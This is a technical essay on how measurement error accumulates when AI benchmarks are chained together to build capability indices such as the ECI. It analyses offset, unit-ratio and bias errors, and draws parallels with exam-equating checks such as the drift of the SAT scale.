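Simulations allow a direct check of the square-root law, because the true offsets are known. Battauz simulated four exam forms of 30 questions each. Every pair of forms shared five questions, except the first and the last, which shared none. Ten routes of one, two or three links connected the first form to the others, and Battauz estimated the offset along each route in 100 simulated data sets. The standard deviation of the estimates averaged 0.078 for routes with one link, 0.106 for two and 0.129 for three. Starting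 from 0.078, the square-root law predicts 0.110 for two links and 0.135 for three.

The law fits well on average but less well for individual forms. For the second form, the error rose from 0.071 with one link to an average of 0.142 with three, faster than the law predicts. For the third form, it rose from 0.085 to 0.134, more slowly than the law predicts. With only 100 data sets, each standard deviation is uncertain by about 7%, and the routes differ in how precise their links are.

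The longer chains in the simulations by Kim and colleagues fit the square-root law less neatly. Random error increased with every additional equating in all five of the tests they studied, but they describe the growth of total error as roughly linear. They judged this from plots, where a square-root curve is hard to tell from a straight line after the first few links. Between three and eleven links, the curve stays within about 5% of a line joining its ends. Their total error also includes some bias, which was smaller than the random error but also tended to grow. The results don't rule out the square-root law, but they aren't a precise test of it.

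The word "drift" can cause confusion here. In statistics, a random walk has drift if its steps have a non-zero average, so a walk of mean-zero errors has none. But Dorans and Haberman use "scale drift" for the shifts that such errors produce. Battauz (2022), in *Testing for differences in chain equating*, instead connects the term with systematic error and proposes a statistical test for differences between routes that are too large to be random. Below, "scale drift" means any gradual change in what a given score stands for, whatever the cause, and "link bias" (μ) means the non-zero average step that statisticians call drift.

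### What accumulated error does to comparisons

The error in the distance between the end benchmarks is the sum of the link errors, and later errors don't tend to correct earlier ones. This sum typically grows from 0.1 units for one link to 0.3 for nine, even though the average error per link shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. If the first nine links make the distance 0.3 units too large, the best guess for the error after 18 links is still 0.3, but the nine new links will typically shift it by another 0.3 in either direction.

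A single random walk can also look like a steady trend. Suppose the nine errors are independent and follow the same distribution, symmetric around zero. The accumulated error then has a probability of (18 choose 9)/2¹⁷, or 37%, of staying on the same side of zero from the first link to the last. So in more than a third of such chains, either every later benchmark appears too hard relative to the first or every one appears too easy, even though no link is biased.

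The accumulated error also changes slowly along the chain. The totals after eight and nine links share eight link errors, so their correlation is 0.94. This means a smooth series isn't evidence that the error is small. If nine links cover five years and their errors add up to +0.3, the series overstates progress by 0.06 units a year, about a tenth of the measured rate. An analyst with only that series can't distinguish this error from slightly faster progress.

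The error in comparing two models comes only from the links between the benchmarks they were tested on. For two models one link apart, the offset error is about 0.1, whether the full chain has two links or twenty.

Comparing two old models that took the same old benchmark requires no links. In the worked example, Old scored −0.8 logits on Easy and P scored 2.2, so P leads by 3.0. If the anchor moves to the other end of the chain, so that Hard has difficulty 0, Old's capability becomes −6.0 and P's becomes −3.0. Both values now depend on the two offsets, but an error in either offset shifts both by the same amount, so P's lead remains 3.0. An index like the ECI has its anchors among recent models, so the values of much older models can be quite uncertain even when the differences between them are not.

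Later links can still affect P's lead if their unit ratios are wrong. The lead of 3.0 is in Easy's units, and converting it to Hard's units requires the unit ratio of every link in between.

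## Errors in the size of the unit

A link's unit ratio is the number of steps on the older benchmark's scale that equal one step on the newer benchmark's scale. The worked example assumed a ratio of 1 for both links, but researchers have to estimate it for real benchmarks.

The ratio between the two tests' units is estimated from the gaps between models that took both, since two models are equally far apart in capability whichever test they take. P and R are 1.35 logits apart on Easy and 1.10 on Middle, which suggests that one Middle logit is worth 1.23 Easy logits. P and Q are 0.81 apart on Easy and 1.10 on Middle, which suggests 0.74. A ratio of 1 is a fair guess from these scores, but three models with such similar capabilities can't give a precise estimate.

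Suppose both ratios are really 1.1, so that one Middle logit is worth 1.1 Easy logits and one Hard logit is worth 1.1 Middle logits. One Hard logit is then worth 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 Easy logits. P's lead over Old is 3.0 Easy logits but only 2.5 Hard logits. New's lead over Old rises from 6.4 to 7.0 Easy logits. Most of the increase comes from the first ratio. Changing only that ratio adds 0.41 Easy logits, because it stretches the whole distance from P, Q and R up to New. Changing only the second adds 0.14, because it stretches only the distance from X, Y and Z up to New.

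### How unit errors multiply

The ratio for a whole chain is the product of the ratios of its links, as in Battauz's formulas for exams. Suppose each estimated ratio equals the true one multiplied by 1 + ε, where the errors ε are independent, average zero and have standard deviation s. After n links, the unit is wrong by the factor

(1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂) … (1 + εₙ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For small errors, ln(1 + ε) is close to ε, so the logarithm of the factor is roughly ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ. This sum is a random walk with a typical size of s√n.

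With s = 0.1 and nine links, the typical size of the error is 0.3, so the unit at the far end is uncertain by about 30%. More exactly, a typical error multiplies the unit by 1.35 or 0.74. With s = 0.07, the rough figure from Costa's two links, the uncertainty is about 21%.

In Battauz's simulations of four exam forms, the square-root law fit well for offsets and even better for units. The standard deviation of the estimated ratio, as a proportion of the true ratio, averaged 6.6% for routes with one link, 9.6% for two and 11.6% for three. Given 6.6% for one link, the law predicts 9.3% for two and 11.4% for three.

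The errors were much larger in Battauz's real example, a mathematics exam for Italian high-school students. The exam had five forms of only 11 questions each, and between 202 and 513 students took each form. The standard error of the unit ratio was about 15% of its value for one link, 29% for two, 39% for three and 46% for the only route with four. The error grew faster than the square-root law predicts, apparently because the two direct links from the first form were the most precise.

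### The error in the total change

A 30% error in the unit at the far end of the chain need not cause a 30% error in the total change, because progress near the anchor passes through few conversions. To find the error in the total, let g be the true gain in capability from one benchmark to the next, so the total change over n links is ng. Suppose the unit is fixed at the first benchmark and each link's overlapping models lie midway between its two benchmarks.

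An error in a link's ratio stretches or shrinks everything beyond that link's overlapping models. For the first link, this is n − ½ gains. For the second it is n − 3/2, and for the last only half a gain. The error in the total change is therefore about

g[(n − ½)ε₁ + (n − 3/2)ε₂ + … + ½εₙ]

Since the errors are independent, their variances add:

variance ≈ g²s²[(n − ½)² + (n − 3/2)² + … + (½)²] = g²s²(n³/3 − n/12)

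The term n/12 hardly matters. For nine links it is 0.75, compared with 243 for n³/3. Dropping it, taking the square root and dividing by ng gives

relative error of the total change ≈ s√(n/3)

For nine links with s = 0.1, this is 17%. The three links nearest the anchor contribute 70% of the variance, and the three furthest away contribute 4%. Equally precise offsets, by contrast, all contribute the same amount.

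The formula holds only while the errors are small, because it leaves out products such as ε₁ε₂. After 36 links with s = 0.1, a typical error makes the unit at the far end 82% too large or 45% too small. Even if stretching and shrinking are equally common, stretching changes the unit more, so the average factor is about 1.2 instead of 1.

Offset errors, by contrast, shrink relative to the total change as the chain gets longer. They add up to σ√n, while the total change is gn, so the relative error is σ/(g√n). The table compares the two kinds of error for σ = 0.1, s = 0.1 and a gain of g = 0.3 capability units per link, or about six and a half months of frontier progress.

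| Links | Total change (capability units) | Error from offsets | Error from unit ratios | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 33% | 6% | 34% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.7 | 11% | 17% | 21% |
| 16 | 4.8 | 8% | 23% | 25% |
| 36 | 10.8 | 6% | 35% | 35% |

The two errors are equal when n = √3·σ/(s·g), which is about six links here and about eight if s is 0.07. In longer chains the unit errors are larger, and over nine links they amount to 0.47 capability units, compared with 0.30 from the offsets.

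### What the position of the anchor changes

Ho and colleagues anchored their scale to an old benchmark, WinoGrande, so the accumulated unit error falls mainly on recent models. Epoch AI anchors the ECI to more recent models. It first fits a raw scale on which the benchmark difficulties add up to zero and the slopes have a geometric mean of 1. It then converts each of the many plausible versions of this scale that the fit produces, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The uncertainty therefore grows with distance from these two models, both towards older models and towards newer models and forecasts.

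The same mistake can have opposite effects under different anchors. In the worked example, changing both ratios from 1 to 1.1 raises New's lead over Old from 6.4 to 7.0 in Easy's unit but lowers it from 6.4 to 5.8 in Hard's unit.

Setting the unit at the middle of the chain halves the relative error of the total change, to s√(n/12), or about 9% for nine links with s = 0.1. This helps when the goal is to measure the whole series in the middle benchmark's units. But the size of an early step relative to a late one is still uncertain by about 30%, because that comparison depends on all nine links.

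Anchoring to two models also introduces an error of its own, since the distance between them sets the unit and researchers can measure that distance only imperfectly. Suppose each anchor's underlying position is uncertain by the equivalent of 1 ECI point, independently of the other's. For a model with an ECI of E, the resulting error is

√((1 − t)² + t²) points, where t = (E − 130)/20

If the two anchors have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the resulting error in a model's score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points halfway between the anchors, 1.2 for GPT-4 at 126 and 2.5 for Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. It would be 4.3 points at 200, and also for an old model at 80. One point is a plausible size for the anchors' error. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for o1, o3 and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all lie between the anchors, are 2.8 to 4.7 points wide. If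 the errors are roughly normal, those widths correspond to standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.4 points.

Epoch AI says it may revisit the two calibration points as new models and benchmarks arrive. Newer calibration points would tend to narrow the intervals of the newest models and widen those of older ones, even with no new evidence about either.

The choice of anchor does not affect the ratio of two gaps, because fixing a different benchmark would rescale both gaps equally. When Ho and colleagues included data from before 2023, they put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61, so the second gap was about 1.6 times as large as the first. The figure of 1.6 still depends on the unit ratios of the links between the older and newer benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues warn that their estimates for the early models are especially unreliable.

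### What the anchor test can detect

Ho and colleagues tested the choice of anchor by refitting the scale with other benchmarks in place of WinoGrande. Changing the anchor benchmark tended to make very little difference to the estimated capabilities and difficulties. They also considered fixing the capabilities of two models instead.

The algebra predicts this. Without the penalty on large values, a new anchor would only relabel the same solution, and the two versions would match exactly after conversion to a common scale. The penalty can make them differ, because changing the unit changes which values count as large. The test can therefore detect a scale that depends heavily on the penalty, or a fitting procedure that finds different solutions for different anchors, but not a wrong unit ratio, because every version uses the same scores and so contains the same error.

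Removing benchmarks is a more demanding test because it changes the links. Ho and colleagues dropped a random selection of benchmarks 100 times and recalculated the rate of progress each time. The median was 0.54 capability units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64, a spread of about 20% either way. The spread reflects offset errors as well as unit errors. It may still be too narrow, because the 100 versions share many scores, and an error that affects most benchmarks would affect most versions.

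### Whether equal steps mean anything

So far, the true unit ratio of a link has meant the ratio that an unlimited number of overlapping models would give under the logistic formula. But using that formula is a choice, and some critics object that equal steps on the resulting scale have no meaning apart from the formula.

A change of variables shows why. Let K = e^C be a new measure of capability and L = e^D a new measure of difficulty. The formula becomes

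score = K^α / (K^α + L^α)

and predicts exactly the same scores as before. Frontier models gain 0.55 a year on the C scale, so they improve by 73% a year on the K scale. Progress is linear on one and exponential on the other, and no benchmark result can show which is right. *Measurement Scale in the Rasch Model*, a note on the version of the formula in which all slopes are equal, gives the usual criterion: if a model fits equally well after a change of unit, the unit is arbitrary. Applied to the change from C to K, the same reasoning makes the equality of steps arbitrary too.

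Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the speed of AI progress need an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Lewis thinks no current measure of AI capability provides one. In the ECI, the spacing of models depends on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. If the shapes could vary freely, the scores would determine the order of the models much better than the distances between them. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, similarly objects to looking for speed-ups and turning points in benchmark scores, most of which have no natural unit.

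Epoch AI, by contrast, describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other quantities need not be linear in ECI points. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 10 points could raise one model's time horizon from 1 minute to 4 minutes and another's from 4 hours to 16 hours.

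In one sense, the ECI is linear by definition. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope of 0.08, a 10-point gain multiplies a model's expected odds of success by about 2.2, wherever the model starts. This gives the unit a precise meaning, which is enough to calculate how unit errors accumulate. Whether two 10-point gains from different starting points are equally impressive still depends on what people value in a model.

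The data also don't show that the curve must be logistic. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. The two did similarly well in cross-validation, which tests predictions of left-out scores. Yet going from 85% to 95% takes three times as much gain in capability as going from 50% to 60% on the logistic curve, and the same amount on the straight line.

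Over a long chain, such differences partly average out if all the benchmarks have similar curves, because each new benchmark repeats the same pattern of stretched and compressed regions. They matter more if the choice of curve changes the unit ratios. For the link from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, Costa's slope was about 7% larger with probits than with logits. If the probit slope were larger by that much at each of nine successive links, the size of the unit at the far end would differ between the two curves by a factor of 1.8. Adding more overlapping models wouldn't remove this difference, because it doesn't come from random noise.

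Exam researchers have the same difficulty with scales that span several school grades. On a grade-equivalent scale, the median student gains one unit a year by definition, but on scales built with item response theory, average gains usually shrink in the higher grades. Yen's *Increasing Item Complexity* describes a frequent result called scale shrinkage: as tests get harder, their questions appear to separate students more sharply, while the students' abilities appear less spread out. The paper examines whether the questions' growing complexity could be the cause.

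*The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* compares eight scales built from the same reading tests, which students across Colorado took between 2003 and 2006. The scales differed in their response model, linking method and method of estimating ability. All eight showed growth slowing from grade to grade, and there was little evidence of scale shrinkage. But the pattern of growth looked different depending on how far these choices stretched or compressed the scale.

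## Errors that repeat in the same direction, and changes in what is measured

Unlike random errors, errors that lean the same way at every link don't cancel. Their average per link is the link bias, μ, which is positive here if links tend to make each new benchmark look harder than it is. After n links, the accumulated bias is nμ, while the typical random error is still σ√n. The bias is the larger of the two when

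nμ > σ√n, or n > (σ/μ)²

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.03 capability units, the accumulated bias equals the accumulated random error after about 11 links, at 0.33 units each. A bias of 0.03 is hard to notice in a single link because the random error is more than three times as large.

| Links | Accumulated bias | Typical random error | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
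| 9 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 36 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 1.24 |

Link bias distorts the measured rate of progress by the same percentage however long the chain is. If frontier models really gain 0.3 units per link, a bias of 0.03 makes the gain look like 0.33, which is 10% too high after either four links or 40. A longer chain reduces the random offset error as a share of the total change, but not the bias. Adding overlapping models doesn't reduce the bias either. Four times as many would halve the random error per link (σ) to 0.05 but leave the bias (μ) at 0.03, so the accumulated bias would overtake the accumulated random error after three links instead of 11.

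Errors in unit ratios can also share a direction, and they then multiply along the chain. For example, noise in the old scores flattens a fitted line like the ones in Costa's audit. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the noise and 0.5 for the overlapping models' capabilities, the fitted slope is on average 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.86 of its true value. The new benchmark's unit then looks 16% too large in terms of the old one's, and five such links would make it look 2.1 times its true size. Linear linking, the method in *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* (Dorans, Lin and colleagues, 2014), avoids this bias if both tests are equally noisy, because it uses the ratio of their standard deviations and so treats both tests alike.

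### Which way a link leans

Anything that raises the overlapping models' scores on the old benchmark or lowers them on the new one makes the link's offset too large. The new benchmark then looks harder than it is, and the formula places later models too high.

| Cause | New benchmark looks | Later models end up |
|---|---|---|
| Developers tuned the overlapping models to the old benchmark | too hard | too high |
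| Developers tuned the overlapping models to the new benchmark | too easy | too low |
| Researchers chose the new benchmark because current models did badly on it | too hard | too high |
| Nearly all scores on the new benchmark are close to zero | too hard | too high, until better scores arrive |
| Models gain points on the new benchmark by guessing, and the formula ignores this | too easy | too low |
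| Mistakes in the old answer key hold down the best models' scores | too easy | too low |

Tuning means training or selecting a model to do well on a particular benchmark. In the worked example, suppose the developers of P, Q and R tuned them to Easy, which raised their results there by 0.3 logits but left their results on Middle unchanged. The average drop from Easy to Middle becomes 2.5 instead of 2.2. If X, Y and Z were tuned to Middle in the same way, the second drop becomes 3.3 instead of 3.0. New's lead over Old then grows from 6.4 to 7.0, even if neither model was tuned.

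The bias disappears if the overlapping models are equally tuned to both benchmarks. Models released before the new benchmark can only have been tuned to the old one, while developers of later models may have focused on the new one. A link that includes both generations will be less biased than one based on either alone.

Reporting only good results inflates scores, as tuning does. When Ho and colleagues found several results for the same model under different settings, they used the highest. The best of three equally noisy results is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so this choice inflates scores most on benchmarks with many reported settings. To reduce the effect of tuning, they left out systems built around a single benchmark, such as the many that pair a model with special software for SWE-bench Verified.

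Scores near zero cause a different problem, because they give little information about how far a benchmark's difficulty exceeds the models' capabilities. Suppose two models with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.5 score 1% and 3% on a new benchmark. The formula gives a difficulty of 4.1. If the stronger model had scored 2%, the estimate would be 5.3, and if it had scored 4%, the estimate would be 3.6. Losing one percentage point moves the estimate more than twice as much as gaining one, so noise that averages zero in the scores pushes the estimated difficulty up on average.

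This bias shrinks once stronger models score in the middle of the range and researchers refit the scale. If they refit it regularly, the bias mainly affects the newest benchmarks. It would accumulate as nμ only if they fixed each benchmark's difficulty soon after release and never revised it.

### A test for tuning

Ho and colleagues looked for tuning by estimating each model's capability from two sets of benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tend to be newer and harder. This left nine reported benchmarks to compare with ten unreported ones. The two sets needed a common anchor benchmark, so they repeated the comparison with different anchors.

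Estimated capabilities were on average 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. To test whether chance could explain this difference, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor. The p-value, which is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 across anchors and averaged 0.22. Ho and colleagues conclude that there is no statistically significant evidence of tuning or selective reporting.

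The test could easily have missed a tuning effect that matters for a long chain. If differences between random splits are roughly normally distributed, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units for those differences, depending on whether the test counted differences in both directions. Only an effect of about 0.2 units or more would have been statistically significant. With one link a year, a smaller bias of 0.12 units per link would account for 22% of the measured trend of 0.55 units a year, so true progress would be 0.43 units a year. After nine links, the accumulated bias would be 1.08 units, compared with a typical random error of 0.3.

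That calculation assumes that every link runs from a benchmark developers have tuned for to one they have not yet tuned for, and that the whole 0.12 comes from tuning. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Developers can report a score on a benchmark without having tuned for it, or tune for one without reporting it, and misclassifying these benchmarks would make the measured difference too small. The two sets also test different skills. The unreported benchmarks in the paper's list include games and recognising places from images, while the reported ones include software repair and advanced mathematics. The difference may therefore come from developers improving models at the skills they care about most, rather than from tuning for particular benchmarks.

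### Benchmarks built from questions that models fail

Some benchmark makers choose questions because an existing model gets them wrong. This makes the benchmark harder for every model, which is the aim, but it can also make it especially hard for the model used in the selection. If that model or closely related models then serve as overlapping models, the link makes the benchmark look harder than it is.

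The AFLite algorithm selects questions by training many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of them. It removes the questions that the classifiers most reliably answer correctly, then repeats this on the rest. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), the language model RoBERTa scored over 90% on each of two datasets before filtering. Afterwards it scored 66.2% on one and 77.7% on the other, drops of at least 1.5 and 0.9 logits. These drops combine the real increase in difficulty with any extra disadvantage for RoBERTa.

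Researchers need to compare several models to separate the two. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four datasets with each of 18 models. Stronger filtering models generally produced harder tests for all models. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Models that shared a pretrained model with the filtering model did much worse still. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same disadvantage in two datasets of questions that people had written to defeat a particular model, but two datasets are too few for a firm conclusion.

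The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filtering model. This is partly noise, since all scores on the hardest filtered sets fell between about 35% and 45%, where a few questions can change a model's rank. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. Disputed answers can limit even an excellent model's score, which creates an error in the opposite direction by placing the best later models too low.

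AFLite's creators also used it to build WinoGrande, the anchor of Ho and colleagues' scale. Two more benchmarks in their dataset, HellaSwag and Adversarial NLI, were built with similar methods. The bias there is probably small, because the models used for selection, such as BERT and RoBERTa for Adversarial NLI, are older than those in the main analysis. The risk is greater when the targeted model is still in use. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, contains 437 questions filtered against GPT-3 and 380 unfiltered ones. The paper reports scores on the two sets separately, so readers can compare models on the unfiltered questions alone.

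Selection can also happen between whole benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham suspects that benchmarks on which top models score poorly tend to attract attention. Suppose five new benchmarks are equally hard for models of a given general capability, but current models have an unexpected weakness or strength on each, with a standard deviation of 0.1 units. If researchers adopt the benchmark with the lowest scores, they will overestimate its difficulty by 0.12 units on average. Later models without that weakness will then appear to have improved more than they have.

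Some of these effects raise later models' scores and others lower them, so even the sign of μ is uncertain for a real chain. Some exam scales have drifted in one direction without any known cause.

### Agreement between neighbours and between the ends

Even a chain with perfect offsets and unit ratios can change what it measures, because each benchmark may resemble the one before it while the last has little in common with the first.

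Correlations show how quickly this can happen. A correlation of 1 means that models have exactly the same relative positions on two tests, and 0 means that a model's position on one doesn't help predict its position on the other. If each test is pictured as an arrow, the correlation between two tests is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so a correlation of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18.2°.

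If each test departs from the previous one in a new and unrelated direction, the correlations multiply, so after five links the first and last tests have a correlation of 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. In the worst case, every departure turns the arrow the same way, so five links turn it by 5 × 18.2° ≈ 91° and the correlation between the first and last tests is about zero.

| Links, each with a correlation of 0.95 | Unrelated departures | All in the same direction |
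|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.77 | −0.02 |

The correlation between the first and last benchmarks can also be higher than 0.77 if later changes in what is measured undo earlier ones. The correlations between neighbouring benchmarks therefore put almost no limit on the correlation between the ends. Even with 0.99 at each link, eleven links reduce it to about zero in the worst case. A steady shift in one direction is plausible for AI benchmarks, because their makers have moved from testing common sense and general knowledge towards testing long reasoning and work with software tools.

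Correlations between real benchmarks are lower than 0.95. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Part of the gap between 0.73 and 1 comes from noise in the scores rather than from differences in what the benchmarks measure.

Other correlations overstate how similar two benchmarks are. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks with sparse data over a long period correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose each model's result on each test has independent noise of 0.2 units, as in earlier examples. If the models' capabilities have a standard deviation of 0.8, two tests will correlate at 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, the same tests will correlate at 0.50. A high correlation across several generations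 of models is therefore weak evidence that two benchmarks measure the same thing.

A change of content also makes a link depend on who took the tests. Dorans and colleagues studied this using simulated 80-question tests covering two subjects and students from three grades. When both tests had the same mix of subjects, the link was nearly the same for all three grades, even if the correlation between abilities in the two subjects was only 0.50. When the mix differed, the link depended on the grade even at a correlation of 0.95.

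Their middle grade had an average ability of 0.15 in the first subject and 0.25 in the second, while the other grades averaged the same in both. On a test with four questions in the first subject for every one in the second, the middle grade's weighted average is 0.17. On a second test with the proportions reversed, it is 0.23. The second test therefore looks 0.06 logits easier for this grade than for the others, however many students take part.

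Changing the mix of subjects can also change the scale's unit. By the paper's formula, moving from a 4:1 mix of two subjects to a 3:2 mix gives a unit ratio of √((13 + 12r)/(17 + 8r)), where r is the correlation between abilities in the two subjects. The ratio is 0.996 for r = 0.95 and 0.95 for r = 0.50. So even with perfect measurement, a change in content can stretch or compress the scale by 5% for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the questions.

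### Inferences that do not compose

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, July 2026) treats this as a general problem with arguments that lead from a benchmark score to a practical decision, such as letting lawyers use an AI research assistant. Its central principle is that good evidence for each of two steps is not necessarily good evidence for the two steps combined.

Reynolds distinguishes two ways such an argument can fail. In the first, one step's conclusion doesn't match the next step's starting point. A model may answer 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers may catch 99% of the made-up citations in an AI system's drafts. A fifth of the final memos could still be defective, because the system may overlook an important case without making anything up, and neither study measured how often that happens. To rule out such gaps, Reynolds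 would check that the end of each step and the start of the next involve the same system, population of cases, test conditions, measured outcome and period.

The second kind of failure can happen even if all five match. Suppose higher benchmark scores predict fewer defective drafts, and reviewers catch 90% of defective drafts on average. The highest-scoring systems may mostly make errors of omission, which reviewers tend to miss. If such a system produces ten defective drafts and reviewers catch only half, five remain instead of the one that the average rate predicts. Combining the steps would be safe if, for drafts of the same quality, a system's benchmark score did not help predict whether the review succeeds.

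In a chain of benchmarks, the steps meet at the middle benchmark. Researchers can check for the first kind of failure fairly easily by comparing the test version, supporting software and scoring rule. The second kind is harder to check. In the worked example, the conversion from Middle to Hard is based on results from models X, Y and Z, but it is meant to hold for P, Q and R too. It can do so only if models with the same true level on Middle have the same expected score on Hard, regardless of their generation. In Dorans and colleagues' simulation, this kind of condition fails for grades when the mix of subjects changes.

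Reynolds also describes a real case of tests that agree with one another but fail at the next step. Jung and colleagues (2026) gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. The questionnaires correlated with one another as theory predicted, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. But the models ranked differently by their answers than by their behaviour in matching tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

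Reynolds accepts that evidence can accumulate along a long chain if each step samples the cases reached by the one before and carries its uncertainty forward. The principle requires testing the links between steps, but it does not imply that long chains are always wrong.

### Does a general factor solve the problem?

The main reply is that AI benchmarks largely measure the same thing. Researchers test this by using factor analysis and related methods to look for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation in scores. If one dimension, a general factor, accounts for most of it, changing benchmarks should make little difference to what the series measures.

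Several studies have found that one factor accounts for much of the variance in benchmark scores. Its share was 75% across 156 language models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). It was almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), although up to three components were larger than chance would explain. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac put the general factor's share at 65.6%, while earlier work with 29 models had found several distinct but correlated capabilities. Epoch AI found that the first component captured about half the variance in the ECI's data. The second, named "Claudiness", was of borderline significance and mainly separated Claude models from the rest.

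If every benchmark reflects the same general factor plus something unique to it, benchmarks ten links apart correlate as well as neighbours do, but if what the benchmarks measure gradually changes, the correlation falls with distance. Checking this directly would take models with informative scores on the benchmarks at both ends, which a long chain lacks. The studies therefore support a common factor among benchmarks that the same models can take, but they don't establish whether the factor in 2026 is the same as in 2019.

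Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found signs of a change in how strongly benchmark scores correlate. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of human intelligence tests. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43.

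The last group contained only four models, so the drop is weak evidence. Four models can produce at most three components, which gives the first one a large share even if the benchmarks are unrelated. Saturation could also have lowered the correlations, since recent models differ little on older tests such as GSM8K. Krakauer calls the results preliminary and notes that general improvement over time inflates correlations across models from different periods. Reynolds cites the change as a reason not to treat the general factor as a fixed property of AI systems.

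Even if a stable factor accounts for 75% of the variance in a benchmark's scores, the unexplained part has a standard deviation half that of the scores. The four-axis index of 2026 therefore does not use a single scale.

Burnham describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

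If the general factor reflects one underlying ability (a "deep" world), a long chain could follow that ability through many changes of benchmark. In a "contingent" world, the factor would last only as long as developers kept improving the same mix of skills. The series would then measure progress on whatever skills each period's benchmarks tested, much like a price index with a changing basket of goods.

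## What exam programmes found when they checked old scales

The formulas so far predict how errors accumulate along a chain. To measure the total error of a real chain, researchers need a second route between its two ends, and AI researchers rarely have one. Exam programmes often do, because they keep old forms and the abilities of their candidates change slowly. They use three checks:

- They give an old form again beside a new one and compare the two directly.
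- They convert a form's scores through a circle of other forms and back to the first, which should leave the scores unchanged.
- They connect the same two forms through two separate chains and compare the results.

### Giving an old form again

An exam programme converts each raw score (roughly, the number of right answers) to a score on a permanent scale. Suppose 40 right answers on an old form earned 500 points when the form was new. Years later, candidates take the old form alongside a new one, and 40 right answers on the old form turn out to be equivalent to 510 points on the new one. The same performance now earns 10 points more, so the scale has drifted upward.

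The direct comparison uses a single link, while the programme carried its own scale to the new form through many. The gap between the two results therefore includes random error and any link bias that built up along the chain.

But the comparison misleads if the old questions have become harder or easier for people of the same ability. If some of the vocabulary has gone out of use, candidates need more ability than before to get 40 answers right. The scale then seems to have drifted upward even if every link was perfect. Leaked questions have the opposite effect. The check also measures only the total drift between two dates, so it can't show which links caused it.

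Researchers have repeatedly checked the SAT's section scales, which run from 200 to 800, since the 1960s. Stewart (1966), in *The Stability of the SAT-Verbal Score Scale*, studied the years from 1944 to 1963. A candidate who scored about 500 in 1963 might have had the same ability as one who scored 465 to 480 in 1948, an upward drift of 20 to 35 points. The scale was highly stable from 1953 to 1963, so Stewart infers that the shift happened between 1948 and 1953. One or two bad links would explain a shift in so short a period better than many small errors of equal size. Limitations of the method ruled out any conclusion about the early 1940s.

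Modu and Stern (1975), in *The Stability of the SAT Score Scale*, checked the next decade. They placed raw scores from 1963 and 1966 forms directly on the scale of a 1973 form, whereas the SAT's regular chain had several equatings in between. With the direct conversion, the candidates of December 1973 would have scored on average 14 points lower on the verbal section and 17 points lower in mathematics. The data did not explain the difference. The direct conversion used the same procedures as the regular equating, so a change of procedure can't be the reason, but a bias in the procedure could have built up over several equatings.

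SAT scores were falling at the time. *Student Change, Program Change* (Turnbull, 1985) links the first part of the decline, mainly in the 1960s, to a larger share of candidates with relatively low developed ability. If the scale was drifting upward, the real decline was larger than the reported one.

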